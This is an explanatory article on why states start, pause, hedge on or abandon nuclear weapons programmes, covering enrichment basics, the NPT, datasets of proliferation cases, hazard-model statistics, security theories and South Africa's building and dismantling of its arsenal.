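# Why states reconsider decisions to pursue or forgo nuclear weapons

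## What does it mean for a state to reconsider a nuclear weapons decision?

A nuclear weapons decision is a government's choice whether to build nuclear weapons. Nine states have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal. About thirty states explored the option between the 1950s and the 1980s, according to *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026). Most of those that came close stopped short or turned back. South Africa built a handful of bombs and later dismantled them. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, waited more than a decade before it began to manufacture weapons, and tested again in 1998. Such decisions stay open for a long time, partly because the work takes years, during which a country's leaders, enemies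 and allies can change.

### The technical path to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, fissile materials in which a chain reaction can run fast enough to explode. Neither exists in nature in usable form, and producing one of them is the hardest part of building a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, estimates that a first weapon takes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

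Making a bomb from uranium requires enrichment. Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are the heavier uranium-238, which an enrichment plant removes, nowadays usually with fast-spinning centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. By the usual measure of enrichment effort, however, making reactor fuel takes roughly two-thirds of the work of making bomb material, because most of the heavier atoms are removed early. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and keeps all 7 uranium-235 atoms. To reach 4.5 percent, it must remove about 845 of the 993 heavier atoms. About 28 heavier atoms remain at 20 percent, 5 at 60 percent, and 1 at 90 percent. (A real plant loses some uranium-235 along the way, but this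 doesn't change the overall pattern much.) This is why Iran caused alarm by enriching to 60 percent, which no other state without nuclear weapons was doing. By October 2023, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks.

While a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Reprocessing too has a civilian purpose, since plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel. Japan has had the technology since the 1970s.

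Once engineers have the fissile material, they have to turn it into metal, cast a core and build a device around it that starts the chain reaction at the right instant. They can try out much of this in a "cold" test, which uses no fissile material and produces no nuclear explosion. The device must also be small and rugged enough to survive the vibration, acceleration and heat of delivery by aircraft or missile. A glossary from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, uses "bomb" only for a device that meets this condition. The armed forces then need training, secure storage and rules on who may order its use.

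Civilian nuclear work covers a good part of this path. It supplies the parts that take longest to build, namely the reactors, the trained staff and sometimes the enrichment or reprocessing plant. Bowen and Moran (2014), in *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, stress that a running civilian programme keeps reducing the remaining effort even where nobody has made a decision about weapons. Civilian work helps much less with the warhead. Levite and Dalton list enrichment beyond 20 percent and the conversion and casting of uranium or plutonium metal as steps with few peaceful uses, though no treaty bans them.

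### Stages, and four kinds of change

Scholars commonly divide progress toward nuclear weapons into exploring, pursuing and acquiring. A government explores when it studies the option without committing to it, as Sweden's did in the 1950s. It pursues when it actively tries to build a weapon, with money, facilities and usually a decision by top leaders. It acquires when it has a working nuclear explosive device.

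Nuclear programmes have not followed this order closely. In 1977, before South Africa had produced any highly enriched uranium, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that it was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. They pressed it to stop, but it went on to build weapons in secret. Brazil dug shafts for test explosions but never carried out a test, and it sealed the site in 1990. Governments can move towards nuclear weapons or away from them, and they can change course in four ways that need separate explanations.

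A state can reconsider by stopping its weapons programme before it has a weapon. South Korea's leaders did this in the 1970s, when the United States threatened to withdraw its protection. The change can also be partial, as when Iran halted its covert weapons programme in 2003 but kept working on enrichment.

Giving up an arsenal is much rarer. South Africa is the only state to have dismantled nuclear weapons that it built itself. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up weapons that the Soviet Union had left on their territory when it broke up. Their choice was also momentous, but it differed from South Africa's because none of the three had decided to build the weapons.

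A government can also start seeking nuclear weapons after deciding to forgo them. Clear examples are hard to find, because states that end up with a bomb have usually kept the option partly open. India comes fairly close, since it paused for years between its 1974 nuclear explosion and making weapons in the late 1980s or early 1990s. North Korea is a more doubtful example. It joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1985, which amounts to a formal promise to forgo them, and tested a nuclear device in 2006. But Bowen and Moran cite the analyst Mark Fitzpatrick's judgement that North Korea remained determined to get the bomb throughout its periods of apparent restraint. If he is right, it concealed its decision to seek the bomb and never reconsidered it.

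Finally, a government or its politicians can reopen the debate and do nothing further. Japanese officials secretly assessed the weapons option after China became a nuclear power in the mid-1960s, and Japan's defence agency did so again in 1995, during a crisis over North Korea. Both times they concluded that Japan should keep relying on American protection. In February 2026 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", and in June Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law. Neither step is a weapons programme, but both make a later decision somewhat easier, and an outsider who expects the worst can easily read them as pursuit.

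### Reversal, hedging and latency

Much of the vocabulary for these movements comes from Ariel Levite, who later ran policy at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. In his winter 2002–03 article *Never Say Never Again*, he asked why the dozens of nuclear-armed states forecast in the 1960s had not emerged. His main answer was that the United States had created a political climate in which governments found it better to hold back. He added that some might one day abandon that restraint.

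In this research, nuclear reversal means a government's decision to slow or stop a weapons programme that it had officially approved. (The wording follows CISAC's *Nuclear Reversal Revisited Again* (2004), the notice for a talk at Stanford University in which Levite updated the argument.) The definition requires an approved programme, so a physicist's private interest in building a bomb does not count. Slowing the programme is enough, and the government need not renounce the bomb permanently. The term can easily be extended to dismantling an arsenal.

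The Washington Institute glossary defines reversal as halting or undoing parts of a nuclear weapons effort and settling, at least for a time, for keeping the option open, and rollback as abandoning nuclear ambitions. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what a government intends to do later, which outsiders may learn only after many years.

Levite called keeping the option open nuclear hedging. He meant a deliberate policy of keeping, or seeming to keep, "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons". The option rests on the state's own technical capacity to produce them within several weeks to a few years. In the most advanced form, the state has enrichment or reprocessing plants and engineers who can turn the plants' output into an explosive. Appearances matter because a state that merely looks able to build a bomb quickly may get some of the same attention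 from its rivals and allies.

Levite's leading example of hedging was Japan, which championed disarmament but had a full set of nuclear fuel plants and a large stock of plutonium. Llewelyn Hughes, whose work Bowen and Moran discuss, instead sees "institutional hedging" in Japan. He argues that Japanese policymakers never adopted hedging as a national strategy but made sure that the formal barriers to a weapon stayed surmountable.

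Latency is the technical ability to build a nuclear weapon, regardless of intent. Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, describes it as having many or all of the technologies, materials and skills that a weapon requires without having an operational one. Bowen and Moran describe hedging as latency with intent, a formula that later writers have adopted. Hedging is therefore deliberate, whereas a country can acquire latency without meaning to as its nuclear power industry grows.

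*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* points out that hedging can be a step towards nuclear weapons or part of a retreat from them, as it arguably was for Iran under the 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme. A government that moves from pursuit to hedging has therefore reconsidered its decision, even though it may still own every centrifuge it had before.

### The nuclear threshold

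At the far end of hedging lies the threshold. The term has circulated for decades without an agreed definition, and Levite and Dalton try to supply one. A threshold state, on their account, has gathered the means to make at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. It also needs an intention to reach that position and stay there at least for a while, a plan for turning the capability into weapons, and some idea of how to profit from it politically. Levite and Dalton place it on a scale with rough times, which in simplified form looks like this:

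| Status | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity, no weapons purpose | More than two years |
| Hedging | A deliberate option that it can still undo | More than six months |
| Threshold | A programme covering fissile material, basic warhead work and means of delivery | Three to six months |
| Beyond the threshold | Finished parts, not yet assembled or fitted to a missile or aircraft | Hours to weeks |
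| Armed | Assembled warheads on their delivery vehicles | Ready |

The scale uses "latency" more narrowly than most writers do, to mean capability that builds up without any plan for a weapon. The broader sense is more useful because it lets us say that some hedging states have much more latency than others.

It is difficult to place an actual country on the scale. A country may have the same plants as a by-product of a civilian programme, because its government chose to stop at that stage, or as the last step before a bomb. For example, Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably build nuclear weapons within months, which would put it at or near the threshold if time were the only test. But they find little public evidence that it plans to do so, and their definition requires a plan.

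It is also hard to measure how close a state is to having nuclear weapons. Fissile material is the easiest ingredient to observe and count, so analysts tend to judge a state by how long it would need to produce enough for one bomb. This measure overestimates the progress of a state with plenty of uranium but no workable warhead, and underestimates that of a state with a finished design and good missiles but little material. Even a nuclear explosion does not show that a state has an arsenal, since India set one off long before it had a stockpile of weapons.

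The people who assess nuclear programmes have their own biases. Iraqi nuclear scientists promised Saddam Hussein a pace of progress that was not technically possible. Foreign experts, who mostly come from states with nuclear weapons, judge a programme by how their own country went about it, perhaps decades ago and with different standards of caution. *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite, 2019) argues that past estimates leaned towards alarm, and that analysts mistook activity with other motives for a determination to get the bomb. If so, some of the states best known for "reversing" a decision to build nuclear weapons may never have firmly made one.

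Sometimes a state may have no settled intention. Leaders disagree, put off the choice, or change their minds as the programme advances, and they have good reasons to mislead outsiders about all of it. Taiwanese officials of the 1970s and 1980s were unusually explicit that their goal was the threshold itself. American intelligence agencies long held that Iran could eventually produce a weapon and that the open question was whether its leaders would decide to.

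### The treaty, the inspectors and the allies

Hedging is possible on this scale largely because of the terms of the 1968 NPT, which came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, and in return they may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

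States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. In practice, inspectors verify that a state's declarations about its nuclear material and facilities are correct and complete. They have no routine mandate to investigate warhead design or missiles. The treaty does not define "manufacture" or limit how much enriched uranium or plutonium a member may produce and store under inspection. Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators understood this, and that many governments would not have signed if they had had to give up the option of building nuclear weapons altogether.

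A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This gives other states little warning if the member needs only three to six months to build a nuclear device. It could start work the day it gave notice and be at least halfway to a device when its obligations lapsed. North Korea first threatened to withdraw in 1993, did so in 2003, and tested a device three years later.

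Many states that could build nuclear weapons rely on an ally's instead. Under extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary, as the United States does for the members of NATO and for Japan and South Korea. The promise substitutes for a national arsenal, and its value depends on whether the ally and its enemies believe it. A security assurance is a weaker, political pledge to respect or support a state's security, with no commitment to fight for it. Ukraine received such assurances in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil.

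Most of the debate over why governments make these choices still starts from three models that the political scientist Scott Sagan set out in "Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?" (1996–97). In the security model, a state seeks nuclear weapons to counter a serious military threat, above all a nuclear one, that it cannot meet by other means. In the domestic politics model, the push comes from politicians, scientists and military officers who stand to gain at home from a weapons programme. In the norms model, leaders build or reject nuclear weapons according to what they believe a modern, respectable state does. Sagan also applied each model to cases of restraint.

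## How often have states changed course, and how is it measured?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had them. Kennedy was drawing on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might follow by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel (Robichaud, *Asterisk*, 2023). He expected many more after that because the cost of a weapon might fall by a factor of two to five.

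McNamara's list was more accurate than Kennedy's warning, because four of the eight states on it built nuclear weapons. China tested one in 1964 and Israel had one within a few years. India and South Africa did not have them until well after 1973, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, including Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list. The large second wave never came. According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, the memo from McNamara's department had listed reasons it might not: cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions, moral pressure and the hope that the weapons would not spread.

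Other forecasts of the period either underestimated or overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1949 American intelligence judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within months of that estimate. The CIA had expected only one new nuclear power between 1966 and 1976, but a year after India's 1974 explosion it listed ten candidates. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea later joined the states that had already set off a device or secretly built one. Robichaud attributes much of the pessimism to an assumption that the barriers were technical. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. A forecaster who assumed this would continue had only to count the countries that were becoming able to build them. Better forecasting also requires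 knowing how often capable governments decide to start, and how often those that start then stop.

### Counting the cases

In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) finds that 31 countries explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Another published summary of the paper gives 16 programmes. About a third of the countries that explored a programme acquired weapons, as did nearly 60 percent of the 17 that launched one.

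The table below follows *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006), by the political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke. They give a reason for each date, which makes it easy to challenge particular dates. They have no separate stage for exploring nuclear weapons, so the second column mostly draws on their notes about earlier interest, some of it doubtful. For North Korea and the five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises, "acquired" means the year of the first test.

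| State | Explored | Pursued from | Acquired | Programme ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1939 | 1942 | 1945 | – |
| Britain | 1940 | 1941 | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 1940 | 1943 | 1949 | – |
| France | – | 1954 | 1960 | – |
| Israel | – | 1955 | 1966 | – |
| China | – | 1956 | 1964 | – |
| India | – | 1964; again 1972 | 1988 | 1965; – |
| Pakistan | – | 1972 | 1987 | – |
| North Korea | – | 1982 | 2006 | – |
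| South Africa | – | 1971 | 1979 | 1990 |
| Germany | 1939 | 1941 | – | 1945 |
| Japan | 1940 | 1943 | – | 1945 |
| Sweden | – | 1946 | – | 1969 |
| Yugoslavia | late 1940s? | 1953; again 1982 | – | 1963; 1987 |
| Taiwan | – | 1967 | – | 1976 |
| South Korea | – | 1971 | – | 1975 |
| Iraq | 1970? | 1973 | – | 2002 |
| Iran | – | 1974; again 1984 | – | 1978; – |
| Argentina | 1950? | 1976 | – | 1990 |
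| Brazil | – | 1978 | – | 1990 |
| Romania | – | 1981 | – | 1989 |

These 21 states made 24 starts, because India, Yugoslavia and Iran each stopped and began again. The data end before Iran's halt in 2003 and omit Libya, which gave up a covert programme that year.

### Why the lists disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as trying to get nuclear weapons. Levite, who described the number of documented reversals as surprisingly large, counted eight more countries as having tried and given up: Austria, Canada, Egypt, Indonesia, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. He also listed Algeria and Libya as still trying in 2002. By the table's count, 10 of the 21 states that sought the bomb got it. Adding Levite's ten countries lowers the apparent success rate from about a half to a third (10 of 31), only because more states are counted as having tried.

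The rules for dating a programme's start matter as much. Jo and Gartzke use the year in which a country's top leader authorised a weapons programme. When they cannot find that year, as often happens with undeclared programmes, they use the year in which nuclear activity visibly increased. They therefore date Iraq's programme to 1973, when it started negotiating for French reactors, and Iran's to 1974, when it founded an atomic energy organisation and signed a ten-year fuel contract with the United States. They record no programme for Egypt, on the grounds that it never obtained the large reactors it would have needed. They date South Korea's programme from an order to explore ways of producing nuclear weapons, which another scholar could reasonably classify as exploring. Their codebook gives two dates for Yugoslavia, 1948 in a heading and 1953 in the explanation beneath it.

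It is also hard to date the end of a programme. In Argentina, President Raúl Alfonsín cut the atomic energy commission's budget by 40 percent in 1984, but the table dates the programme's end to a joint declaration with Brazil in 1990. If slowing a programme counts as reversal, as it does in Levite's definition, then Argentina reversed six years earlier, soon after the return of civilian rule. A researcher testing whether democratisation leads to restraint could get different results depending on the date used. In the table, Iraq's programme lasts until 2002, although UN inspectors had destroyed it after the 1991 Gulf War. Taiwan's ends in 1976, although Taiwanese officials still described the nuclear threshold as their goal in the 1980s.

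Even possession has no agreed criterion. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's dates, requires an explosive device that the country can deliver, so a nuclear test is neither necessary nor sufficient. It also counts a programme as pursuit even if its only aim is to be able to build a weapon at short notice, which includes some of what other scholars call hedging. Jacques Hymans, writing in the *Nonproliferation Review*, describes how American intelligence changed its criterion for North Korea. In the 1980s analysts asked whether the country would develop and test a weapon. By the early 1990s they asserted that it had weapons, because it had allegedly gathered enough fissile material for one and intended to use it for that purpose. North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006, so its date of acquisition varies by more than a decade depending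 on the criterion.

Sources also differ on whether to count the states where the Soviet Union left nuclear weapons behind. Levite listed Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as states that had attained nuclear weapons and given them up. Our World in Data leaves them out because they never had operational control of the warheads. The number of states that have given up an arsenal is four if these three are included and one if they are not.

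### From dates to yearly chances

Researchers use hazard models to estimate how likely a change was in any given year, which a list of cases alone does not show. These models come from the study of survival times in medicine and engineering. The hazard is the chance that a state makes the change in a given year if it has not already done so.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has a 1 percent chance each year of starting a weapons programme. Its chance of getting through one year without starting is 0.99, and its chance of getting through 30 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.74. The chance that it starts at some point is the remainder:

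1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 percent

At 3 percent a year, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent. Differences in the yearly chance that are too small to notice from one year to the next therefore have a large effect over 30 years. Among 50 such countries, we would expect about 13 programmes in the first case and 30 in the second.

In practice the hazard varies between countries and over time. A common form of the model is

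h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard, each x is a feature of the country in that year, such as having a nuclear-armed rival, and each b is the weight given to that feature. If having such a rival triples the hazard, a country that would have a 1 percent yearly chance of changing course without one has a 3 percent chance with one. Researchers estimate the weights by comparing the countries that changed course in a given year with those that could have but did not. Years without a change, such as Japan's decades without a programme after 1945, are therefore also evidence.

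The dates in the table are enough for a crude estimate of how often countries start weapons programmes. Jo and Gartzke's data cover 192 countries up to 2002, or 8,278 "country-years" (one country observed for one year). Countries had no programme in about 7,700 of these, and they started one 24 times, a rate of roughly 0.3 percent a year. Researchers add explanatory variables because this average combines countries that had strong reasons to want a bomb with countries that could not have built one.

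Once a programme was running, change was much more common. The table contains about 260 years in which a state had a programme but no weapon. In that time, 13 programmes stopped and nine produced a first weapon, or about 5 percent and 3.4 percent a year. At those rates, about 34 of every 100 new programmes would have stopped within ten years, 24 would have produced a weapon, and 42 would still have been running. Change was rare after the first weapon. In the table's roughly 325 years of armed states, only South Africa gave up its weapons, a rate of 0.3 percent a year.

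Part of that drop may be an effect of having the bomb, because military commands, budgets and habits of thought come to depend on it. But the states that acquired it were also, on the whole, the ones that wanted it most, and crude rates cannot separate the two explanations.

### What the statistical studies found

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset around the three stages of exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. They analysed it with hazard models, which estimate how soon a country moves to a given stage, and multinomial logit, which estimates how a country's circumstances in a given year affect the odds that it is in one category rather than another. Proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, a threatening environment, the lack of a security guarantee from a great power, and weak integration in the world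 economy.

The results on threats and guarantees fit Sagan's security model. The trade result is harder to classify. A government with few trading partners has less to lose from sanctions, but it may also have few partners because it is already on bad terms with much of the world.

Jo and Gartzke instead split the process into having a weapons programme and having weapons. They also constructed a measure of latency that gives a country one point for each of seven resources: uranium deposits, metallurgy, chemical engineering, nuclear engineering, electronics and explosives expertise, nitric acid production, and electricity. The measure needs only public statistics. For example, a country that makes crude steel or aluminium gets the point for metallurgy. The scores correlate closely with two earlier indexes (0.987 and 0.910). However, the measure captures little about enrichment and reprocessing,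 so the time needed to build a bomb could differ by years between two countries with all seven points.

*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the 2007 article for which they built these data, linked the existence of a nuclear weapons programme to security concerns and technical capability. It linked possession of the weapons to security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics. NPT members were less likely to start a programme, but the article did not find that the treaty had held back proliferation worldwide.

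Neither design was mainly about reversal, but Eleonora Mattiacci and Benjamin Jones built it into their model in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans* (2016). They treat proliferation as nonlinear, meaning that a state can go from no programme to pursuit, from pursuit to a weapon, or back again. Their multistate model has a separate hazard for each of these moves, so the same condition can make one move more likely and another less likely. A model that only tracks moves towards a weapon could show, for example, that latent states pursue weapons more often, but not how often they stop.

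One of Mattiacci and Jones's two main results is that latency makes states more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, and also more likely to reverse course. They argue that a capable state gives up less by stopping because it could restart later. This fits well with hedging. It also means that a reversal by a highly capable state may be less of a commitment than it looks. Three of the 13 stops in the table, those of India, Yugoslavia and Iran, were followed by a restart 6 to 19 years later.

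*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. This can be true even if latency makes pursuit more likely, since a country can run imported reactors on imported fuel without being able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The latency finding is therefore no reason to expect a weapons programme in every country that builds a nuclear power station.

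Mattiacci and Jones's other main result is that the nonproliferation regime (the NPT and the rules and institutions around it) discourages states without a programme from starting one, but makes states that already have one less likely to reverse. The regime may make governments more reluctant to stop, perhaps because stopping openly would mean admitting to a violation. Alternatively, it may change which governments start programmes.

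A treaty that deters half-hearted governments from starting weapons programmes can lower the average rate at which governments give up their programmes, even if no government becomes more determined. In a hypothetical group of 20 governments with programmes, ten are half-hearted and ten are determined. Each year 10 percent of the half-hearted and 2 percent of the determined give up, for an average of 6 percent. If a treaty had deterred eight of the half-hearted governments from starting, the average among the remaining 12 would be about 3.3 percent. A statistical model can adjust for this if it includes a good measure of determination, but governments with secret programmes hide their determination more carefully than anything else.

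### How much weight the numbers can bear

Estimates of how often states stop are imprecise because there are very few cases. With 13 stops in 262 years of unarmed programmes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly chance of stopping is about 2.6 to 8.5 percent. Over ten years, that becomes 23 to 59 percent, leaving aside the chance of getting the bomb first. Comparisons between groups are less certain than this overall average, because a study that divides the same 13 stops by threats, allies, trade, regime type and treaty membership has only a handful of cases for each comparison.

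These 13 cases are also not all independent decisions. Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes in the same declaration, and Brazil had expanded its own partly in response to Argentina's. Germany and Japan stopped because they lost the Second World War, and outsiders dismantled Iraq's programme. Without Germany, Japan and Iraq, the yearly rate falls to just under 4 percent. Iran's first stop, in 1978, came with a revolution, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a reconsidered decision either.

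Secrecy probably makes the lists undercount early reversals. A programme that lasts for decades and builds large plants is likely to come to light eventually, but one that a government studied, started and dropped within two years may leave only a few papers in a closed archive. Inspectors discovered only in the 1990s that Romania had secretly separated plutonium, by which time the government that ordered it had fallen.

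Levite's complaint about reading weapons intent into ambiguous activity points to the opposite error, which is counting events that never happened. If a dataset dates a programme from the purchase of reactors or the opening of a research centre, it can count a government that only wanted electricity or prestige as seeking the bomb, then add a second false event, a reversal, when that government cancels the project for lack of money. Such misreadings could also explain some of the link between latency and change in both directions, since countries with large nuclear industries have more activity to misread. Levite warned in 2002 that such problems in the evidence might have skewed the theories built on it. In a later chapter he called for high-quality primary data, which in practice means waiting for archives to open and officials to talk.

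Later studies can also treat uncertain coding decisions as fact. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which works for the US government, built a model to predict proliferation and tested it by "back-casting", or predicting past years and comparing the results with the historical record. For that record they used Singh and Way's categories, which they labelled "truth". A model can do well on such a test by reproducing the coders' judgements, including the mistaken ones. Studies of alliances, sanctions and military attacks have the same problem whenever they rely on lists like these for when nuclear programmes started and stopped.

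## Does a change in outside threats explain the change of course?

The statistical studies found that countries in threatening surroundings start nuclear weapons programmes more often than others. The security model's explanation is that no world government protects states from one another, so each must defend itself. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), Sagan describes how this view presents the history as a chain reaction. The Soviet Union built the bomb because the United States had it. Britain and France feared the Soviet Union and doubted that America would risk its own cities for them. China had faced American nuclear threats in the 1950s, India had lost a war to China, and Pakistan had lost one to India.

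The same reasoning applies to restraint. If a threat fades, or leaders decide that they had overestimated it, nuclear weapons may no longer be worth having. Protection from an ally can have the same effect. Realist scholars, who explain state behaviour mainly by power and threats, often cite Argentina and Brazil. The two had not fought each other since 1828, and realists argue that they ended their programmes in 1990 because they recognised that neither endangered the other.

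In this simple form, the model predicts far too many nuclear-armed states. Kenneth Waltz, the school's best-known theorist, wrote that no country had managed to stop another that was determined to acquire nuclear weapons. Yet Iraq, South Korea and Taiwan faced serious threats for decades, and none has nuclear weapons.

### Willingness and opportunity

Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, try to repair the model by including the rival's decision whether to attack. A state needs both the willingness to build nuclear weapons, which it has when the gain in security exceeds the cost of the programme, and the opportunity to finish before a rival attacks. If the rival expects a preventive attack to harm it less than living next to a new nuclear power would, the state is in danger even without an explicit threat. It must then either stop or hope to keep the programme secret. Debs and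 Monteiro find no case in which a state facing this danger kept its programme secret until it had a weapon.

Military strength makes a state less willing to build nuclear weapons but gives it more opportunity to do so. A weak state gains the most from a bomb, but its enemies have the most to lose if it succeeds and can attack it without suffering much harm. A strong state needs a bomb less but can deter an attack while it builds one. Weak states without a protector therefore cannot get nuclear weapons, even though they may well have the most use for them.

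A fully reliable ally removes a state's reason to build nuclear weapons, while a less reliable one may leave that reason in place but make the state too risky to attack. On this account, a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it faces a grave threat and either has superior conventional forces or has an ally that protects it but does not cover all its interests.

The theory explains why so many governments started programmes and then stopped. Some became safer, and others realised that a stronger enemy would never let them finish. It also means that a government can change course without feeling more or less threatened, if the military balance shifts or an ally loses interest.

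Debs and Monteiro also argue that bad management can delay a bomb, but that a state gives up only if its security environment changes fundamentally. Brazil is a difficult case for this claim. One of their epigraphs quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, who said that building a bomb there would be stupid because "We have no threats." By Jo and Gartzke's dates, Brazil had a weapons programme throughout his time in office. Debs and Monteiro can answer that Brazil never finished it, as their theory predicts. But if Brazil started without a serious threat, a reduction in threat can hardly be the main reason it stopped.

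### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that a government continues its programme while

pB − C − sL > H

Here p is the chance that the programme succeeds, B is the value of an arsenal to the government, and C is the remaining cost. The chance of severe punishment, such as a military attack or crippling sanctions, is s, and L is the damage it would do. H is the value of the best alternative, such as relying on an ally. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

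| Situation | p | B | C | s | L | Value of continuing | H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 0.20 | 50 | 25 | 20 | Continue |
| Punishment becomes likelier | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 0.35 | 50 | 17.5 | 20 | Stop |
| The alternative gets worse | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 0.35 | 50 | 17.5 | 10 | Resume |

In the first row, continuing is worth 50 − 15 − 10, or 25, which is more than the 20 available elsewhere. Then a rival acquires aircraft that can reach the enrichment plant, and s rises to 0.35. The government stops, as it would with these figures once s reached 0.3. Later its ally begins to withdraw troops, and H falls to 10. The government resumes, although an attack is just as likely as when it stopped and the bomb is worth no more to it.

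A fading threat mainly lowers B. In the first row, a fall from 100 to just under 90 would end the programme. B would have to fall much further for a state that already has its weapons. Its p is 1, and it has already spent most of the money, so C covers only upkeep. If upkeep costs 5 and the other figures stay as in the first row, B has to fall below 35 before giving up the arsenal makes sense. This may be one reason states so rarely disarm. Britain and France both kept their nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, even though the threat that best explains why they built them had largely gone.

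The inequality also assumes that punishment ends when the programme does. Suppose the government in the second row expects the same punishment whether or not it stops. We must then also subtract the expected damage of 17.5 from the value of the alternative, which leaves 2.5. Continuing is still worth 17.5, so the government continues. South Africa's leaders came close to reasoning this way in 1977.

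### How South Africa got the bomb

South Africa had large uranium deposits, and in the 1960s its scientists secretly developed their own enrichment method. In 1969 the prime minister, John Vorster, set up a committee to study "peaceful nuclear explosives" for mining. In 1974 he turned this research towards a deterrent and approved a test site in the Kalahari, according to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study that draws on South African and IAEA documents.

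A coup in Portugal in April 1974 led to independence for Angola and Mozambique, which South Africa's white minority government had regarded as a buffer. In 1975 South Africa intervened in Angola's civil war with covert American support. Cuba sent troops to fight for the other side, the Soviet Union supplied them, and the US Congress cut off American aid. South Africa's leaders concluded that they would have to face Soviet-backed forces alone.

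South Africa's government was also under growing pressure over apartheid, its system of racial rule over the black majority. When the United States and other countries demanded in August 1977 that South Africa abandon its test site, its diplomats expected sanctions no matter what it did about the bomb. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, recalled the conclusion: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

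P. W. Botha, then South Africa's defence minister, approved plans for a nuclear arsenal in April 1978. He became prime minister that autumn and in 1979 set a target of seven weapons. The first device was ready by the end of that year, and the first that an aircraft could deliver was ready in December 1982. The programme was small, with an annual budget of about 10 million rand in the early 1980s and no more than 25 million by the end of the decade.

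Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, describe South Africa's three-phase nuclear strategy. First, the country would leave others unsure whether it had nuclear weapons. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would secretly tell the United States and other powers that it had them. If they still did not help, it would announce the weapons publicly and perhaps test one. "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running," Botha said. South Africa wanted to frighten Washington into intervening and did not intend to bomb anyone.

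In September 1985, with sanctions hurting and a state of emergency in force, ministers reviewed the programme. They dropped plans to produce plutonium but kept the target of seven weapons and paid for better facilities.

### How South Africa gave it up

The war in Angola reached a stalemate in 1987. South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed a settlement in New York on 22 December 1988. It gave independence to Namibia, which South Africa had ruled and used as a base for the war, and provided for 50,000 Cuban troops to leave Angola.

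Botha had a stroke in January 1989, and F. W. de Klerk succeeded him as president in September. De Klerk almost immediately asked a group of officials and ministers to review the nuclear programme. In November he ordered the programme ended, and in February 1990 he gave the final order to dismantle the weapons. Technicians melted down the uranium cores, and officials destroyed the blueprints. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement that September.

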